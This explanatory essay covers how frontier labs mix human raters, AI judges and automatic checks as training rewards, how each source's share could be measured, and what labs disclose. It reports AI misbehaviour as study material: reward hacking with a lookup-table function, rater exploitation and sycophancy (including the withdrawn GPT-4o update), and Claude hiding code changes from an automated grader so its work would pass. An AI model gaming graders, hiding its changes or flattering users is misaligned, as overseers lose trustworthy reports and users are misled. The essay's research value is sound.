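# The Undisclosed Mix of Human and AI Feedback in Frontier Model Training

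## How human raters, AI judges and automatic checks supply rewards

A large language model learns in two phases. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge body of writing, after which it can continue a document but cannot reliably answer a question. Post-training then shapes how the model answers and acts. Much of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces an answer, the answer receives a score, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score, called the reward signal, can come from people, other AI models, or a program that checks the answer. The companies that build the most capable models, often called frontier labs, use all three, but the leading closed labs do not publish the proportions.

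*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook by one of the developers of the openly documented Tülu 3 models, includes two prompts that show how the sources of reward differ. One is "Explain the concept of opportunity cost in economics," and the other requests a Python function, fib(n), that returns the nth Fibonacci number. The economics prompt has no single right answer, so a grader has to weigh clarity, accuracy, completeness and helpfulness. The function is right or wrong depending on the numbers it returns.

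Both prompts can first be used in supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate example answers and involves no reward. People used to write most of these examples. Lambert writes in *Lecture 7*, a set of slides that accompanies the book, that text from stronger models has now largely replaced human-written ones. After this stage, training usually treats the two prompts differently.

### Human comparisons and the reward model

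For the economics prompt, the established method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers sample two or more answers from the model and ask a person which is better. The person's choice is called a human comparison or human preference label.

Asking a person about every answer during training would be far too slow. Developers therefore train a second model, the reward model, to predict what people would choose. It takes a prompt and an answer and outputs one number. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons, connects those numbers to choices:

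P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Suppose the reward model gives 1.5 to an explanation of opportunity cost with a worked example and 1.0 to a bare definition. The gap is 0.5, so the predicted probability that a rater prefers the fuller answer is 0.62. A gap of 2 would raise the probability to 0.88. Adding ten points to both scores would not change the probability, because it depends only on the difference between them.

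Training fits the reward model's predictions to the choices people made. For each comparison, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.47 if the rater picked the fuller answer and 0.97 if the rater picked the bare definition. The training algorithm adjusts the reward model to lower the average penalty over all comparisons.

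People take no part in the next stage. The language model generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and the reinforcement learning algorithm uses those scores to update the language model. Each complete attempt at a task is called a rollout, and there can be far more rollouts than answers that people have read. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) released 64,832 human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. These comparisons covered at most about 130,000 different summaries, while the reinforcement learning run that followed used a million rollouts.

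*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known early recipe, which OpenAI used to build InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors supplied the human data. For each of roughly 33,000 prompts, a labeler ranked four to nine answers, yielding 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons. Reinforcement learning then used 31,000 other prompts with no human labels. A reward model trained on the rankings scored 256,000 rollouts, about as many answers as the contractors had ranked. But OpenAI reused this reward model for language models of three sizes, so the same human rankings supplied the rewards for at least 768,000 rollouts.

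The human comparisons used to train reward models are also noisy. Labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time in Ouyang and colleagues' InstructGPT project and 72% of the time in Stiennon and colleagues' project. The InstructGPT reward models predicted the choices of labelers whose comparisons they had not been trained on about 70% of the time. Part of the disagreement reflects real differences in taste, which no reward model could remove. The rest is error, which reinforcement learning applies to every rollout the reward model scores. Both projects subtracted a penalty from the reward when the language model drifted too far from its starting point, because a reward model is least reliable on answers unlike those it was trained on.

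Some developers skip the reward model. Direct preference optimization, a method from 2023, trains the language model directly on the labeled pairs. It uses the same kind of human judgments as reward-model training, but has no separate model to score new answers.

### Labels and grades from AI judges

A developer can also ask a language model to choose between the two economics answers. The model receives the prompt, the answers marked A and B, and often a written principle to apply, as in constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022. In early versions, the developer compared the probabilities that the model assigned to the letters "A" and "B". Now the model more commonly writes out its reasoning before it picks. Both methods produce a synthetic preference pair, which can train the same reward model through the same formula. The finished reward model does not show which of its training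 labels came from people.

AI feedback is any label, score or critique that a model produces and developers use to train a model. A major advantage is its low cost. Lambert estimates that a human preference label costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, and that an AI label costs less than a cent. At those rates, a dataset the size of the Reddit comparisons would cost at least $65,000 to label with people and under $650 with a model.

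Lambert passes on a rule of thumb among practitioners that human data has high noise and low bias, while synthetic preference data has low noise and high bias. An AI judge that favors a certain style will favor it every time, and studies have found that language models tend to prefer their own answers to those of other models. Human data may be more biased than the rule suggests. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists length, formatting quirks and annotator biases among the superficial features to which reward models built on preferences tend to overfit. Adding more raters won't remove a bias that most of them share.

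An AI judge can also grade rollouts directly during training, with no preference pairs at all. The crude way is to request a mark from 1 to 10. A more structured way is to give the judge a rubric, a list of criteria for one prompt or one kind of task. In the scheme of Gunjal and colleagues, each criterion carries a weight, and the judge decides whether the answer meets it:

reward = (sum of the weights of the criteria met) / (sum of all the weights)

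A model might answer the economics prompt by saying that opportunity cost is the value of the next best alternative you give up, and that if you spend an hour studying instead of working, the cost is the wages you could have earned. The rubric below is an invented example, but it uses the weights that Gunjal and colleagues assigned to essential, important, optional and "pitfall" criteria.

| Criterion | Weight | Met? | Points |
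|---|---|---|---|
| Defines the cost as the value of the next best alternative (essential) | 1.0 | Yes | 1.0 |
| Gives a concrete example that names the alternative (important) | 0.7 | Yes | 0.7 |
| Mentions that the cost need not be money (optional) | 0.3 | No | 0 |
| Avoids adding up every alternative given up (pitfall) | 0.9 | Yes | 0.9 |

The answer earns 2.6 of 2.9 points, a reward of 0.90. Without the studying example it would earn 1.9 points, a reward of 0.66, so the algorithm would push the model toward answers with examples. In a looser variant, the judge receives the whole rubric and returns one overall mark. Gunjal and colleagues got their strongest results with this variant. They found fixed weights easier to interpret, but brittle and hard to tune.

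They tested the idea by training a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on medical questions. On 1,000 held-out prompts from HealthBench, a benchmark of clinical conversations with physician-written rubrics, the model scored 23.9% after training on plain 1-to-10 marks and 35.9% after training on rubrics that a model had written using a reference answer. That gap may overstate the benefit, because HealthBench grades by rubric, which favors a model trained on rubrics. The same paper reports smaller gains on multiple-choice science questions, which aren't graded by rubric.

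### Automatic checks

The coding task needs no rater or judge. A developer runs the model's function against known cases, such as fib(0) = 0, fib(1) = 1 and fib(10) = 55. The reward is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise, though some setups give partial credit for the proportion of tests passed. The check is simpler in mathematics, where a script extracts the final answer and compares it with the known one. Rewards of this kind are called verifiable rewards, and Gunjal and colleagues point out that they amount to a rubric with a single item, which a program can mark.

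A check of this kind is objective, but it measures only what it was written to test. The three tests above would give full reward to a function that stored the numbers 0, 1 and 55 and returned them for the tested inputs. They would also pass the textbook recursive solution, which is correct but becomes far too slow for large n. Better tests would catch both problems, but only if someone thought to write them.

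*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that even in mathematics and coding, where answers can be checked automatically, developers may also want to reward style, consistency or length. So an AI judge may still score responses to the Fibonacci prompt, using a rubric for the readability of the code or the explanation beside it. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, describes work in which combining verifiable rewards for closed problems with rubric rewards for open questions produced better results than using either alone. It also describes rubrics that penalize faulty reasoning steps in a mathematical solution even when the final answer is right.

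On-policy distillation, in which a "teacher" model gives token-by-token guidance, has also become common in recent training recipes. It does not fit neatly into any of the three categories.

### Where the sources mix

The sources of reward are less separate in practice than the description so far suggests. In a "human" comparison, a person judges text that a model usually wrote, under instructions that the developers chose. Those instructions affect what a human label means. OpenAI, for example, had the InstructGPT labelers put helpfulness first when they labeled training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations.

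When a model provides the feedback, people often supply the standard it applies. Humans wrote the principles in Anthropic's original constitution. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) describes how OpenAI used GPT-4 itself as a classifier to check whether outputs broke a set of human-written rules. Rubrics may come from experts, from models, or from a model working from an expert's answer. In the HealthBench experiment, human-written rubrics led to a score of 34.8%, close to the 35.9% for model-written rubrics based on reference answers. Without reference answers, model-written rubrics led to a score of 32.0%. Gunjal and colleagues take this as evidence that human guidance matters even when a model writes the rubrics. That seems fair for this experiment, but it covered only one small model in one field, and in other datasets a stronger model may have written the reference answers.

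Human labels can also shape AI judges. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) alternates between training one model to write rubrics and another to grade by them, and rewards both for reproducing people's rankings of pairs of answers. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), which deals with models that handle images, generates five candidate rubrics for each labeled pair and checks whether a rubric supports the original preference. In both cases, human choices shape the grader, which then works without people. *JudgmentBench* (2026) cites work that does the reverse, using rubrics to generate synthetic preference data, which could then train an ordinary reward model.

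Automatic checks also involve human judgment. Someone chose to test fib(10), and many math and coding tasks began as problems that people set for other people. Models can write tests and problems too, so an outsider who reads that a reward is "verifiable" learns how it was computed but not who decided what counts as success.

All this makes the human contribution hard to count. Suppose a lab tunes a judge on 50,000 human comparisons and the judge then grades five million rollouts. One could accurately describe that training as almost entirely AI feedback, or as a small amount of human feedback spread over many rollouts.

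The difference matters because a model can cheat each source in a different way. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early RLHF paper, warned that its models had an incentive to exploit quirks of the labeling process. Stiennon and colleagues report that labelers in that project rated the model's summaries highly, while the researchers thought them fairly poor. Researchers now study this danger as rater exploitation, in which a model learns to win human raters' approval through their errors rather than through better answers. Training on human comparisons can reward whatever persuades a hurried contractor. Persuasion doesn't help a model pass unit tests, but training on them can reward a program that only stores the expected answers, such as 0, 1 and 55. An AI judge has its own weaknesses, some of which may come from the people whose labels were used to tune it.

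Researchers who study rater exploitation by training a small model against human raters need to know how closely that setup resembles the training of the models people use. If human judgment supplies most of the reward in production, the experiment is directly relevant to those models. If it supplies only a small part, or reaches the model only through an AI judge, the results may still carry over, but showing this takes further argument. Lambert observes that no study has mapped the balance between human and AI feedback across all domains, and that frontier labs treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage, which gives them a reason not to disclose it. The proportions in which these labs use people, AI judges and automatic checks therefore remain unclear, as does how much outsiders can establish about them.

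## What a share of feedback can mean

A lab could report its mix of human and AI feedback by number of labels, money spent, number of scored rollouts, or each source's effect on which answers training reinforces. These measures can give very different figures for the same training run.

### Labels and what they cost

Label share is the fraction of preference labels that people made. If a lab bought 200,000 human comparisons and had a model label another 2,000,000 pairs, its label share would be about 9% (200,000 of 2,200,000).

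Spending share is the fraction of the feedback bill that goes to a given source. At $5 for a human comparison and one cent for an AI label, the lab pays $1,000,000 for human labels and $20,000 for AI labels, so the human spending share is 98%. These prices fit Lambert's 2026 estimates, and the share changes little with the human price. It would be 91% at $1 a comparison and 99% at $10. Lambert's AI price assumes a model such as GPT-4o, and a judge that reasons at length before choosing could cost more. Even at ten cents per AI label, 83% of the money would go to people. A lab can therefore have a large budget for human data and a small human label share.

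The share of spending can also change while the training data stay the same. Lambert notes that the cost of human labor stays roughly constant while models get cheaper for the same performance. If the price of an AI label fell to a tenth of a cent, the invented lab's human share of spending would rise to 99.8% with the same labels. Spending also includes some labels that teams buy but discard before training.

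One problem with label share is that it depends on what counts as one label. If the invented lab's contractors ranked four answers at a time, as some InstructGPT labelers did, the 200,000 comparisons would come from about 33,000 rankings. Counting each ranking as one judgment would cut the human label share from 9% to under 2%.

Some pairs are labeled without any person or model comparing the two responses. Lambert gives the example of asking a model for a poem about a goldfish twice, once with an instruction to start each sentence with the letter g and once without. The developer pairs the two poems under the prompt that includes the instruction and marks the poem written with it as better. A lab could count such pairs as AI feedback, put them in a separate category or leave them out, and each choice gives a different label share.

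Labels also differ in how much a model learns from them. Lambert describes research in which the best results came from sending a set of difficult cases to people and most of the data to an AI judge. Under that policy, the 9% of labels that people made could cover most of the cases the judge would have got wrong.

### Who scores the rollouts

Scoring share is the fraction of rollouts that a given source scores. Suppose the invented lab trains a reward model on its human comparisons alone, and this model scores 15% of the rollouts during reinforcement learning. AI judges, automatic checks and a reward model trained on the AI labels score the rest. The human-trained reward model has a scoring share of 15%, while people have a scoring share of zero because no person scored any rollout directly. If asked how much human feedback it used, the lab could honestly give either figure.

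If the lab had instead pooled all its labels to train a single reward model, a log of who scored what would not separate the human contribution from the AI one. Multiplying the 15% scoring share by the 9% label share gives 1.4%, but that would be the human part only if every label were equally informative. A lab that sends hard cases to people does so because it expects some labels to be more informative than others.

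Scoring shares can also add up to more than 100%, because several sources may score the same rollout. If an automatic check scores every rollout and a reward model scores 15% of them, the shares add up to 115%.

A share also depends on the unit used to measure it. *MAI-Thinking-1*, Microsoft AI's technical report on a reasoning model, describes one supervised training mixture in which helpfulness and safety data made up 33% of the samples but only 2% of the tokens, the pieces of text a model processes. The two measures could differ in a similar way in reinforcement learning that combines short chat answers with long coding sessions.

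Labs also grade rollouts that they never train on. Microsoft AI typically grades 16 attempts at a task and drops the task if the pass rate falls outside a set range. Only the remaining tasks get another 128 attempts. A scoring share computed over all graded rollouts could therefore differ from one computed over the rollouts used to update the model.

### How much each source moves the reward

A feedback source can score every answer and still have no effect on training. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, the model writes a group of answers to each prompt. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of spread. The result, called the advantage, sets how strongly training pushes the model toward or away from that answer. Suppose a safety judge gives full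 marks to all eight explanations of opportunity cost in a group. Subtracting the average removes the judge's contribution, even though its scoring share is 100%.

Influence share is meant to capture this. It is the fraction of the differences in reward between rollouts that a source accounts for. Suppose the total reward is a weighted sum:

R = Σ w_k R_k

Here R_k is the score from source k, and w_k is the weight the developers gave it. Variance, the square of the standard deviation, measures how much the total differs from one rollout to another. Covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together, and the covariance of a quantity with itself is its variance. Therefore:

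Var(R) = Cov(R, R) = Cov(Σ w_k R_k, R) = Σ w_k Cov(R_k, R)

Dividing both sides by Var(R) splits the number one into a part for each source:

influence share of source k = w_k Cov(R_k, R) / Var(R)

The shares add to one by construction, provided the rewards differ at all.

If two independent signals each have a weight of 1, and their standard deviations are 2 and 1, their variances are 4 and 1. The total variance is 5, so their influence shares are 80% and 20%. If the signal with the smaller standard deviation comes from a human-trained reward model, its influence share is only 20%, even though both signals score every rollout and have the same weight.

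*CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) gives a more lopsided example, with three rewards and a group of four rollouts. One reward varies much more than the others, and its variance alone makes up 91.1% of the variance of the sum. Adding its small covariances with the other two rewards brings its influence share to 93.3%.

When signals overlap, the formula by convention divides each overlap equally between the two sources involved. This can produce odd results when signals pull in opposite directions. Suppose the signal with standard deviation 2 is a quality score that favors long answers, and the one with standard deviation 1 is a length penalty. If their correlation is −0.6, the quality score has an influence share of 108% and the penalty has −8%. The penalty matters because it offsets some of the differences the quality score creates, but a pie chart could not show its negative share.

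The shares also depend on the algorithm. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes normalizing each reward separately within the group before adding them up. Signals with standard deviations of 2 and 1 would then both have a standard deviation of 1, and their shares would change from 80% and 20% to 50% each. One of the paper's experiments trains models to call software tools, with a correctness reward from −3 to 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1. If the two rewards were independent and each took only its lowest and highest values, equally often, correctness would have an influence share of 97% under a plain sum and 50% under separate normalization.

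When different sources score different prompts, each source's share also depends on how the training algorithm scales rewards. Suppose half the groups contain chat answers that only the human-trained reward model scores, with a standard deviation of 0.1 inside each group. The other half contain programs that only tests score, and half of the programs in each group pass, which gives a standard deviation of 0.5. Standard GRPO rescales every group to the same spread, so the human-trained model accounts for half of the variance in advantages across the run. Liu and colleagues note that some developers, including DeepSeek for its V3.2 model, don't divide by the standard deviation. The variances would then be 0.01 and 0.25, and the human-trained model's share would fall to 4%.

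Influence also changes during training. If a format check and an independent correctness check have equal weights, and half the answers pass each, both have an influence share of 50%. Once 98% of answers have the right format, the format check gives nearly all of them the same score and its share drops to 7%, though it may have shaped the model a great deal early on. Liu and colleagues found that when one objective is much easier than the others, the model is often optimized mainly for that objective whatever the weights, so a list of reward weights is weak evidence about influence.

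### When one reward controls another

The formula assumes that rewards are added together, but often they aren't. Some developers give an answer one reward only if it reaches a threshold on another, more important reward. In Hu and colleagues' coding experiments, a program can earn a bonus for speed only if it passes every test.

Suppose a model writes four versions of the Fibonacci function. Two fail the tests and receive 0. The other two pass, receive 1, and run equally fast, so each also gets a speed bonus of 0.5. The totals are 0, 0, 1.5 and 1.5. If we treat the bonus as one more term in the sum, the formula assigns 67% of the influence to the tests and 33% to speed, because only passing programs can get the bonus. But the tests account for all of the difference between the programs. Without the bonus, the totals would be 0, 0, 1 and 1, and GRPO would turn them into exactly the same advantages.

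A gated reward can matter only when its condition is met. Before reinforcement learning, the largest model in Hu and colleagues' coding experiments passed all the tests on about 15% of held-out problems. On similar problems, the roughly 85% of its programs that failed a test would have received the same reward regardless of their speed.

Other developers use a lower-priority reward only to break ties, and Microsoft AI uses both tie-breaking and gating. A tie-breaking reward has no fixed weight to put in the formula, because it affects only the groups where the main reward ties, and it alone decides the outcome there. If the main reward separates answers in 70% of groups, the tie-breaker acts in at most 30%, and possibly fewer, because it can also give every answer the same score.

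That 30% can depend on choices that have nothing to do with human feedback. Suppose the main reward is pass or fail and each attempt has an 86% chance of passing. In groups of eight attempts, all eight pass about 30% of the time, while in groups of sixteen, all sixteen pass about 9% of the time. If the model improves until 98% of attempts pass, groups of eight will tie about 85% of the time. A human-trained reward model that breaks ties could therefore go from a minor influence to the main one during a single run, with no new human labels. For schemes like this, counting the groups that each reward decides is more informative than the covariance formula.

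### Influence on one trait

Someone who studies rater exploitation may care less about the total reward than about one habit it encourages, such as sycophancy, the tendency to go along with what a user says. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, provide a way to measure this. Let s be the amount of a trait in an answer, and let ω be the answer's probability after a training update divided by its probability before. For a trait that an observer can score from the prompt and answer alone:

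change in the average level of the trait = Cov(ω, s)

If sycophantic answers tend to become more likely, average sycophancy rises by exactly this covariance. The equation is a form of the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how natural selection changes a trait's average.

Soubki and colleagues tested it on a small Qwen model that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Hints in the training prompts were answers suggested by another person, and the reward depended only on whether the model answered correctly. The hints were right 10% to 90% of the time, depending on the training condition. To measure sycophancy, the researchers compared how often the model chose a particular wrong answer when the hint suggested it and when the hint suggested a different wrong answer. The equation's estimates closely tracked the measured changes.

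The same idea gives a version of influence share for a single trait. If each update changes an answer's probability roughly in proportion to its advantage, source k accounts for this part of the pressure on the trait:

w_k Cov(R_k, s) / Cov(R, s)

This is an approximation, because all answers share the model's parameters, so making one more likely also changes the likelihood of others. Even so, a signal's overall influence share can differ greatly from its share of the pressure toward a particular behavior. In the earlier example of two independent signals with influence shares of 80% and 20%, the larger could be an automatic check unrelated to flattery, while the smaller could come from a human-trained reward model that tends to score flattering answers higher. The human-trained model would then account for 20% of the differences in reward but all of the direct pressure toward flattery.

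An automatic check is not always neutral in this way. If hints are right 90% of the time, answers that follow them will often be correct, so a check for correctness can unintentionally reward agreement with the hints. In a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each, Soubki and colleagues found that a trait that was not part of the reward rose when it was positively correlated with rewarded quality and fell when the correlation was negative. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents a related framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

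### What would change without the human labels

People who use any of these measures often want to know how the model would differ if the lab had removed the human labels. To find out directly, the lab would train a second model without those labels and compare the two.

The counterfactual effect of a feedback source can differ sharply from its influence share. Suppose a human-trained reward model and an AI judge give identical scores, perhaps because the lab tuned the judge on the same comparisons. Each has an influence share of 50%. Removing either one changes nothing, because GRPO computes the same advantages from the remaining scores. Removing both would leave no reward, so counterfactual effects need not add up to 100%.

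Late in training, the model may almost never trigger a safety gate, so the gate's influence share will be close to zero. But without the gate, the other rewards might lead the model back to unsafe answers.

The lab must also decide what "removed" means in the experiment. It could delete the human comparisons or have an AI judge relabel the same pairs. It could also keep or remove the judges that people tuned and the rubrics that people wrote. Relabeling the pairs tests whether people's choices matter given everything else the lab has built. Removing every human contribution would test something much broader, and probably isn't possible for a model whose pretraining text came largely from people.

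Each measure suits a different research question and requires different records from a lab.

| Research question | Suitable measure | Records needed |
|---|---|---|
| How much labeling do people still do? | Label share | Label counts by source, with a stated unit |
| How much does the lab pay for human judgment? | Spending share | Vendor and computing bills |
| Which graders does the model face in training? | Scoring share | A log of the graders for each rollout |
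| Whose judgments separate rewarded answers from the rest? | Influence share, or a count of groups decided | Each grader's score for each rollout, and the rule for combining them |
| Which grader encourages flattery? | Influence on that trait | The same scores, plus a measure of flattery in each answer |
| Would the model behave differently without human labels? | Counterfactual effect | A second training run |

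The last two rows matter most for research on rater exploitation. Scoring share is still useful as a first check, because a human-trained reward model that scores no rollouts cannot reward flattery during reinforcement learning. Human labels may reach the model by other routes, though. The invented lab could truthfully report a human share of 9%, 98% or 15%, and readers could not tell from any of those figures whether its human labels had taught the model to flatter.

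## Statements by labs that keep their training methods private

When a lab releases a closed model, its main public account of the model is a system card, or model card, which deals mostly with safety tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, is more than 200 pages long, but its section on the training process covers post-training in one sentence that names no source of reward. Labs have been more open in some research papers, and OpenAI was unusually open in 2025, when it had to explain why an update had gone wrong.

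### Constitutional AI and its label counts

In 2022, Anthropic published the ratio of human to AI labels for an experiment in *Constitutional AI*. Bai and colleagues tried to train a model to be harmless without asking people to label harmful answers. Instead, they wrote a "constitution" of 16 short principles for each stage of training, most of them about identifying or avoiding some kind of harm.

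The first stage uses critique and revision:

1. A model that human feedback has made helpful, but not harmless, answers a prompt designed to provoke a bad answer. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for help getting into a neighbor's wifi, and the model recommends an app.
2. The model receives a principle picked at random and an instruction to criticize its own answer. It writes that breaking into someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal.
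3. The model rewrites the answer to fix the problem. It can repeat the critique and the rewrite several times, with a new principle each time.
4. The researchers fine-tune a pretrained model on the revised answers, mixed with ordinary helpful answers so that it stays useful.

This stage is supervised fine-tuning, so rewards enter only in the second stage. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to each harmful prompt, and a feedback model reads both along with a principle. The researchers record how much probability the feedback model puts on each answer and use those probabilities as the label. Suppose it puts 70% on answer A. If p is the probability that the reward model gives to A, the training penalty is:

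penalty = −0.7 ln p − 0.3 ln(1 − p)

The penalty is smallest when p is 0.7, which corresponds to a score gap of 0.85 in the Bradley-Terry formula. When a person simply picks A, the penalty is −ln p, which keeps falling as the gap widens. A firm human choice therefore pushes the two scores further apart than an uncertain AI label does.

Bai and colleagues trained one reward model on about 135,000 human comparisons of helpfulness and about 183,000 AI comparisons of harmlessness, so humans supplied about 42.5% of the labels. They then used that model to score rollouts during reinforcement learning.

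The 42.5% is an average of two extremes, since people made all of the helpfulness comparisons and none of the harmlessness ones. It is also a poor measure of how much each kind of label influenced the model. In one variant, the feedback model reasoned in writing before it chose, and its probabilities came out close to 0 or 1. The researchers got better results by limiting them to between 40% and 60%. A 60% label corresponds to a score gap of only 0.41, so each AI label in that variant had a weaker effect on training than a firm human one. Because both sets were used to train a single reward model, its scores also can't be separated into a human part and an AI part.

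The label count leaves out other human contributions. People also supplied the principles and the feedback used to train the helpful starting model, and they wrote about 42,000 of the 183,000 harmful prompts, while a model wrote the rest. The experiment predates the first public release of Claude, so its ratio is not a guide to the mix behind current models.

### Anthropic's wording since Claude 4

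Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 names three post-training techniques: human feedback, constitutional AI and training of selected character traits. By then the constitution drew on outside documents such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

Anthropic explained character training in a 2024 post, *Claude's Character*. The method is a variant of constitutional AI in which the principles describe traits, such as curiosity, instead of harms. Claude writes user messages relevant to a trait, writes several replies to each, and ranks the replies by how well they fit the trait. A preference model learns from the rankings. Anthropic's researchers chose the traits and checked how each one changed the model's behavior, but Claude generated all the training data.

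So two of the three techniques on the 2025 list use labels from a model. Neither that count nor the fact that human feedback is listed first shows how much of the mix came from each source. The list would be equally accurate if one technique had scored 95% of the rollouts. It is also incomplete, since Anthropic introduces it as "a variety of techniques including" these three. It leaves out automatic checks, although the same card has a chapter on reward hacking, in which a model earns credit for a task without doing it properly.

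In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its list of principles with a much longer prose constitution that explains what values it wants Claude to have and why. Anthropic wrote in the announcement that Claude uses the constitution to produce several kinds of synthetic training data, including rankings of possible responses. These rankings are AI preference labels, but Anthropic didn't say in the announcement how many there are or compare them with human labels.

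Anthropic's later cards describe the aim of post-training but not the method. The September 2026 card for Fable 5.1 says only that post-training aimed to make the model an assistant whose behavior matches the values in the constitution. The phrases "human feedback" and "Constitutional AI" no longer appear in the passage. Anthropic (2026) uses nearly the same sentence for Claude Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and Opus 5.5 in its Transparency Hub, a set of web pages that summarize the cards.

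Anthropic's description of its training data has also changed. The 2025 version included data from labeling services and paid contractors. The 2026 version lists public and private datasets and "synthetic data generated by other models", with no mention of contractors. Someone who compared only these passages could conclude that Anthropic had stopped using human raters.

In the next section of the 2026 card, however, Anthropic still writes that it engages workers through data platforms, and that they help improve its models through "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". The paragraph is almost identical to the one in the 2025 card and could be a leftover, but someone at Anthropic did revise it, replacing a reference to standards in an "Inbound Services Agreement" with one to procurement contracts. Whoever made that change could also have removed preference selection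 but left it in, so Anthropic probably still collects human comparisons. It remains unknown how many it collects, and whether it uses them to train a reward model, tune an AI judge or only help staff choose between versions of a model.

Small changes in wording are weak evidence of a change in practice. The Transparency Hub entries for three models released within weeks of each other describe user data differently. The Sonnet 5.5 entry says the training mix "may also include" feedback, bug reports and data that users have permitted Anthropic to use. The Haiku 5.5 entry says the mix does include them, and the Opus 5.5 entry says only "user data". The differences could reflect three separate data policies, but hurried writing seems more likely.

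In a passage about honesty on the same hub, Anthropic reports that during some training exercises, Claude hid code changes from the automated system that graded its work so that the work would pass. To test whether Claude would admit this, Anthropic gave models records of these sessions and asked them to summarize what they had done. Sonnet 5.5 mentioned the hidden changes 96.2% of the time. This means that an automated grader scored some of Claude's training and that the model learned ways to fool it. The grader could have been a set of tests, an AI judge or both.

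The hub also describes tests in which AI models grade Claude's behavior. In one, another Claude model scored answers to 1,350 pairs of political requests. In another, an AI reviewer read about 4,100 simulated sessions for flattery and seven other kinds of misleading behavior. Anthropic evidently trusts models to grade at this scale, so it is plausible that models also grade during training. But a lab can use an AI grader to test a finished model without using the grader's scores as a training reward.

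This was Anthropic's wording up to early October 2026. It has since released a newer model with its own system card, according to its *Claude Fable 5.2* product page.

### Model graders in OpenAI's research

OpenAI has published two methods that show how a model can supply rewards for safety. Mu, Helyar and colleagues described the first in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024). Researchers break the desired behavior into short statements that are true or false of an answer, such as "contains an apology" or "uses judgmental language". A grader model estimates the probability that each statement is true. A weighted sum of those probabilities is then added to the score from a reward model trained for helpfulness:

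total reward = helpfulness score + Σ w_i × (probability that statement i is true)

Suppose a user makes a request that the model should decline, and the model writes two refusals. In this example, with invented numbers, an apology has a weight of +0.5 and judgmental language a weight of −1, and each weight is multiplied by the grader's estimate of the probability that the feature is present. The helpfulness model gives 1.2 to a short, polite refusal and 1.3 to a longer one that lectures the user. The grader's estimate for an apology is 90% in both, while its estimate for judgmental language is 10% in the short refusal and 80% in the lecture. The totals are 1.55 for the short refusal and 0.95 for the lecture. The lecture scores slightly higher on helpfulness alone, but adding the rules puts the polite refusal well ahead.

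In the paper's experiments, this method reached an F1 score of 97.1 (here a combined measure of safety and usefulness), compared with 91.7 for a baseline that relied on human feedback about safety. OpenAI announced that it had used such rewards since GPT-4. Human judgment still affects training through the statements, a small set of human-labeled examples and the helpfulness model. OpenAI did not say in the announcement how often the rules change which answer scores highest in production, so the formula cannot be used to calculate a share of influence.

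Guan and colleagues (2024) developed the second method, deliberative alignment, for OpenAI's reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. A model first receives a prompt and the relevant part of OpenAI's safety policy, then writes its reasoning and an answer. A judge model that can also see the policy discards the poor attempts. OpenAI then trains the model on the rest with the policy text removed from the prompts, so the model has to learn to recall the policy. In the reinforcement learning that follows, the judge scores answers to safety-related prompts without seeing the chain of thought, because the researchers did not want to reward reasoning that merely looks good.

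No person writes or compares answers for this safety data, but the judge applies a policy that people wrote. By the end of 2024, OpenAI therefore had a documented way to train refusals with almost no human preference labels. The paper does not cover how OpenAI rewards a good explanation or a pleasant tone.

### What the withdrawn GPT-4o update revealed

In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic. It praised poor ideas and endorsed users' doubts and angry impulses. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the second of OpenAI's two posts about the failure, contains one of the most specific public statements by a closed lab about its reward mix.

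According to that post, OpenAI trains with several reward signals at once, and the choice and relative weights of these signals shape the resulting model. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI judged that the changes together had weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also said that user feedback can favor more agreeable answers.

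This is a claim about influence share, which labs almost never discuss. It fits how summed rewards work, since adding an independent signal lowers the older signals' influence shares even if their weights don't change. But the post gives no figures and doesn't identify the primary signal, which could have been a reward model trained on paid raters' comparisons, an AI judge or some combination.

The episode also makes it harder to treat "human feedback" as one ingredient. Users who click a thumbs-up button and paid raters both provide it, but the user wanted something from the answer, rates it on its own and has no instructions to follow, while the paid rater compares answers under guidelines that the lab wrote. If the primary signal did come from paid raters, then their feedback had been restraining a habit that users' feedback encouraged, and a single figure for the human share would not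 have shown this.

OpenAI released the update after its offline evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behavior felt slightly off, but none of the tests that decided a release measured sycophancy. The case is direct evidence that OpenAI used approval from real users in the reward for a widely used model, and that it partly blamed this signal for the model's flattery. The evidence covers only one update in 2025, and does not establish whether the thumbs data remained in later mixes or how much weight it had.

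### OpenAI's current cards

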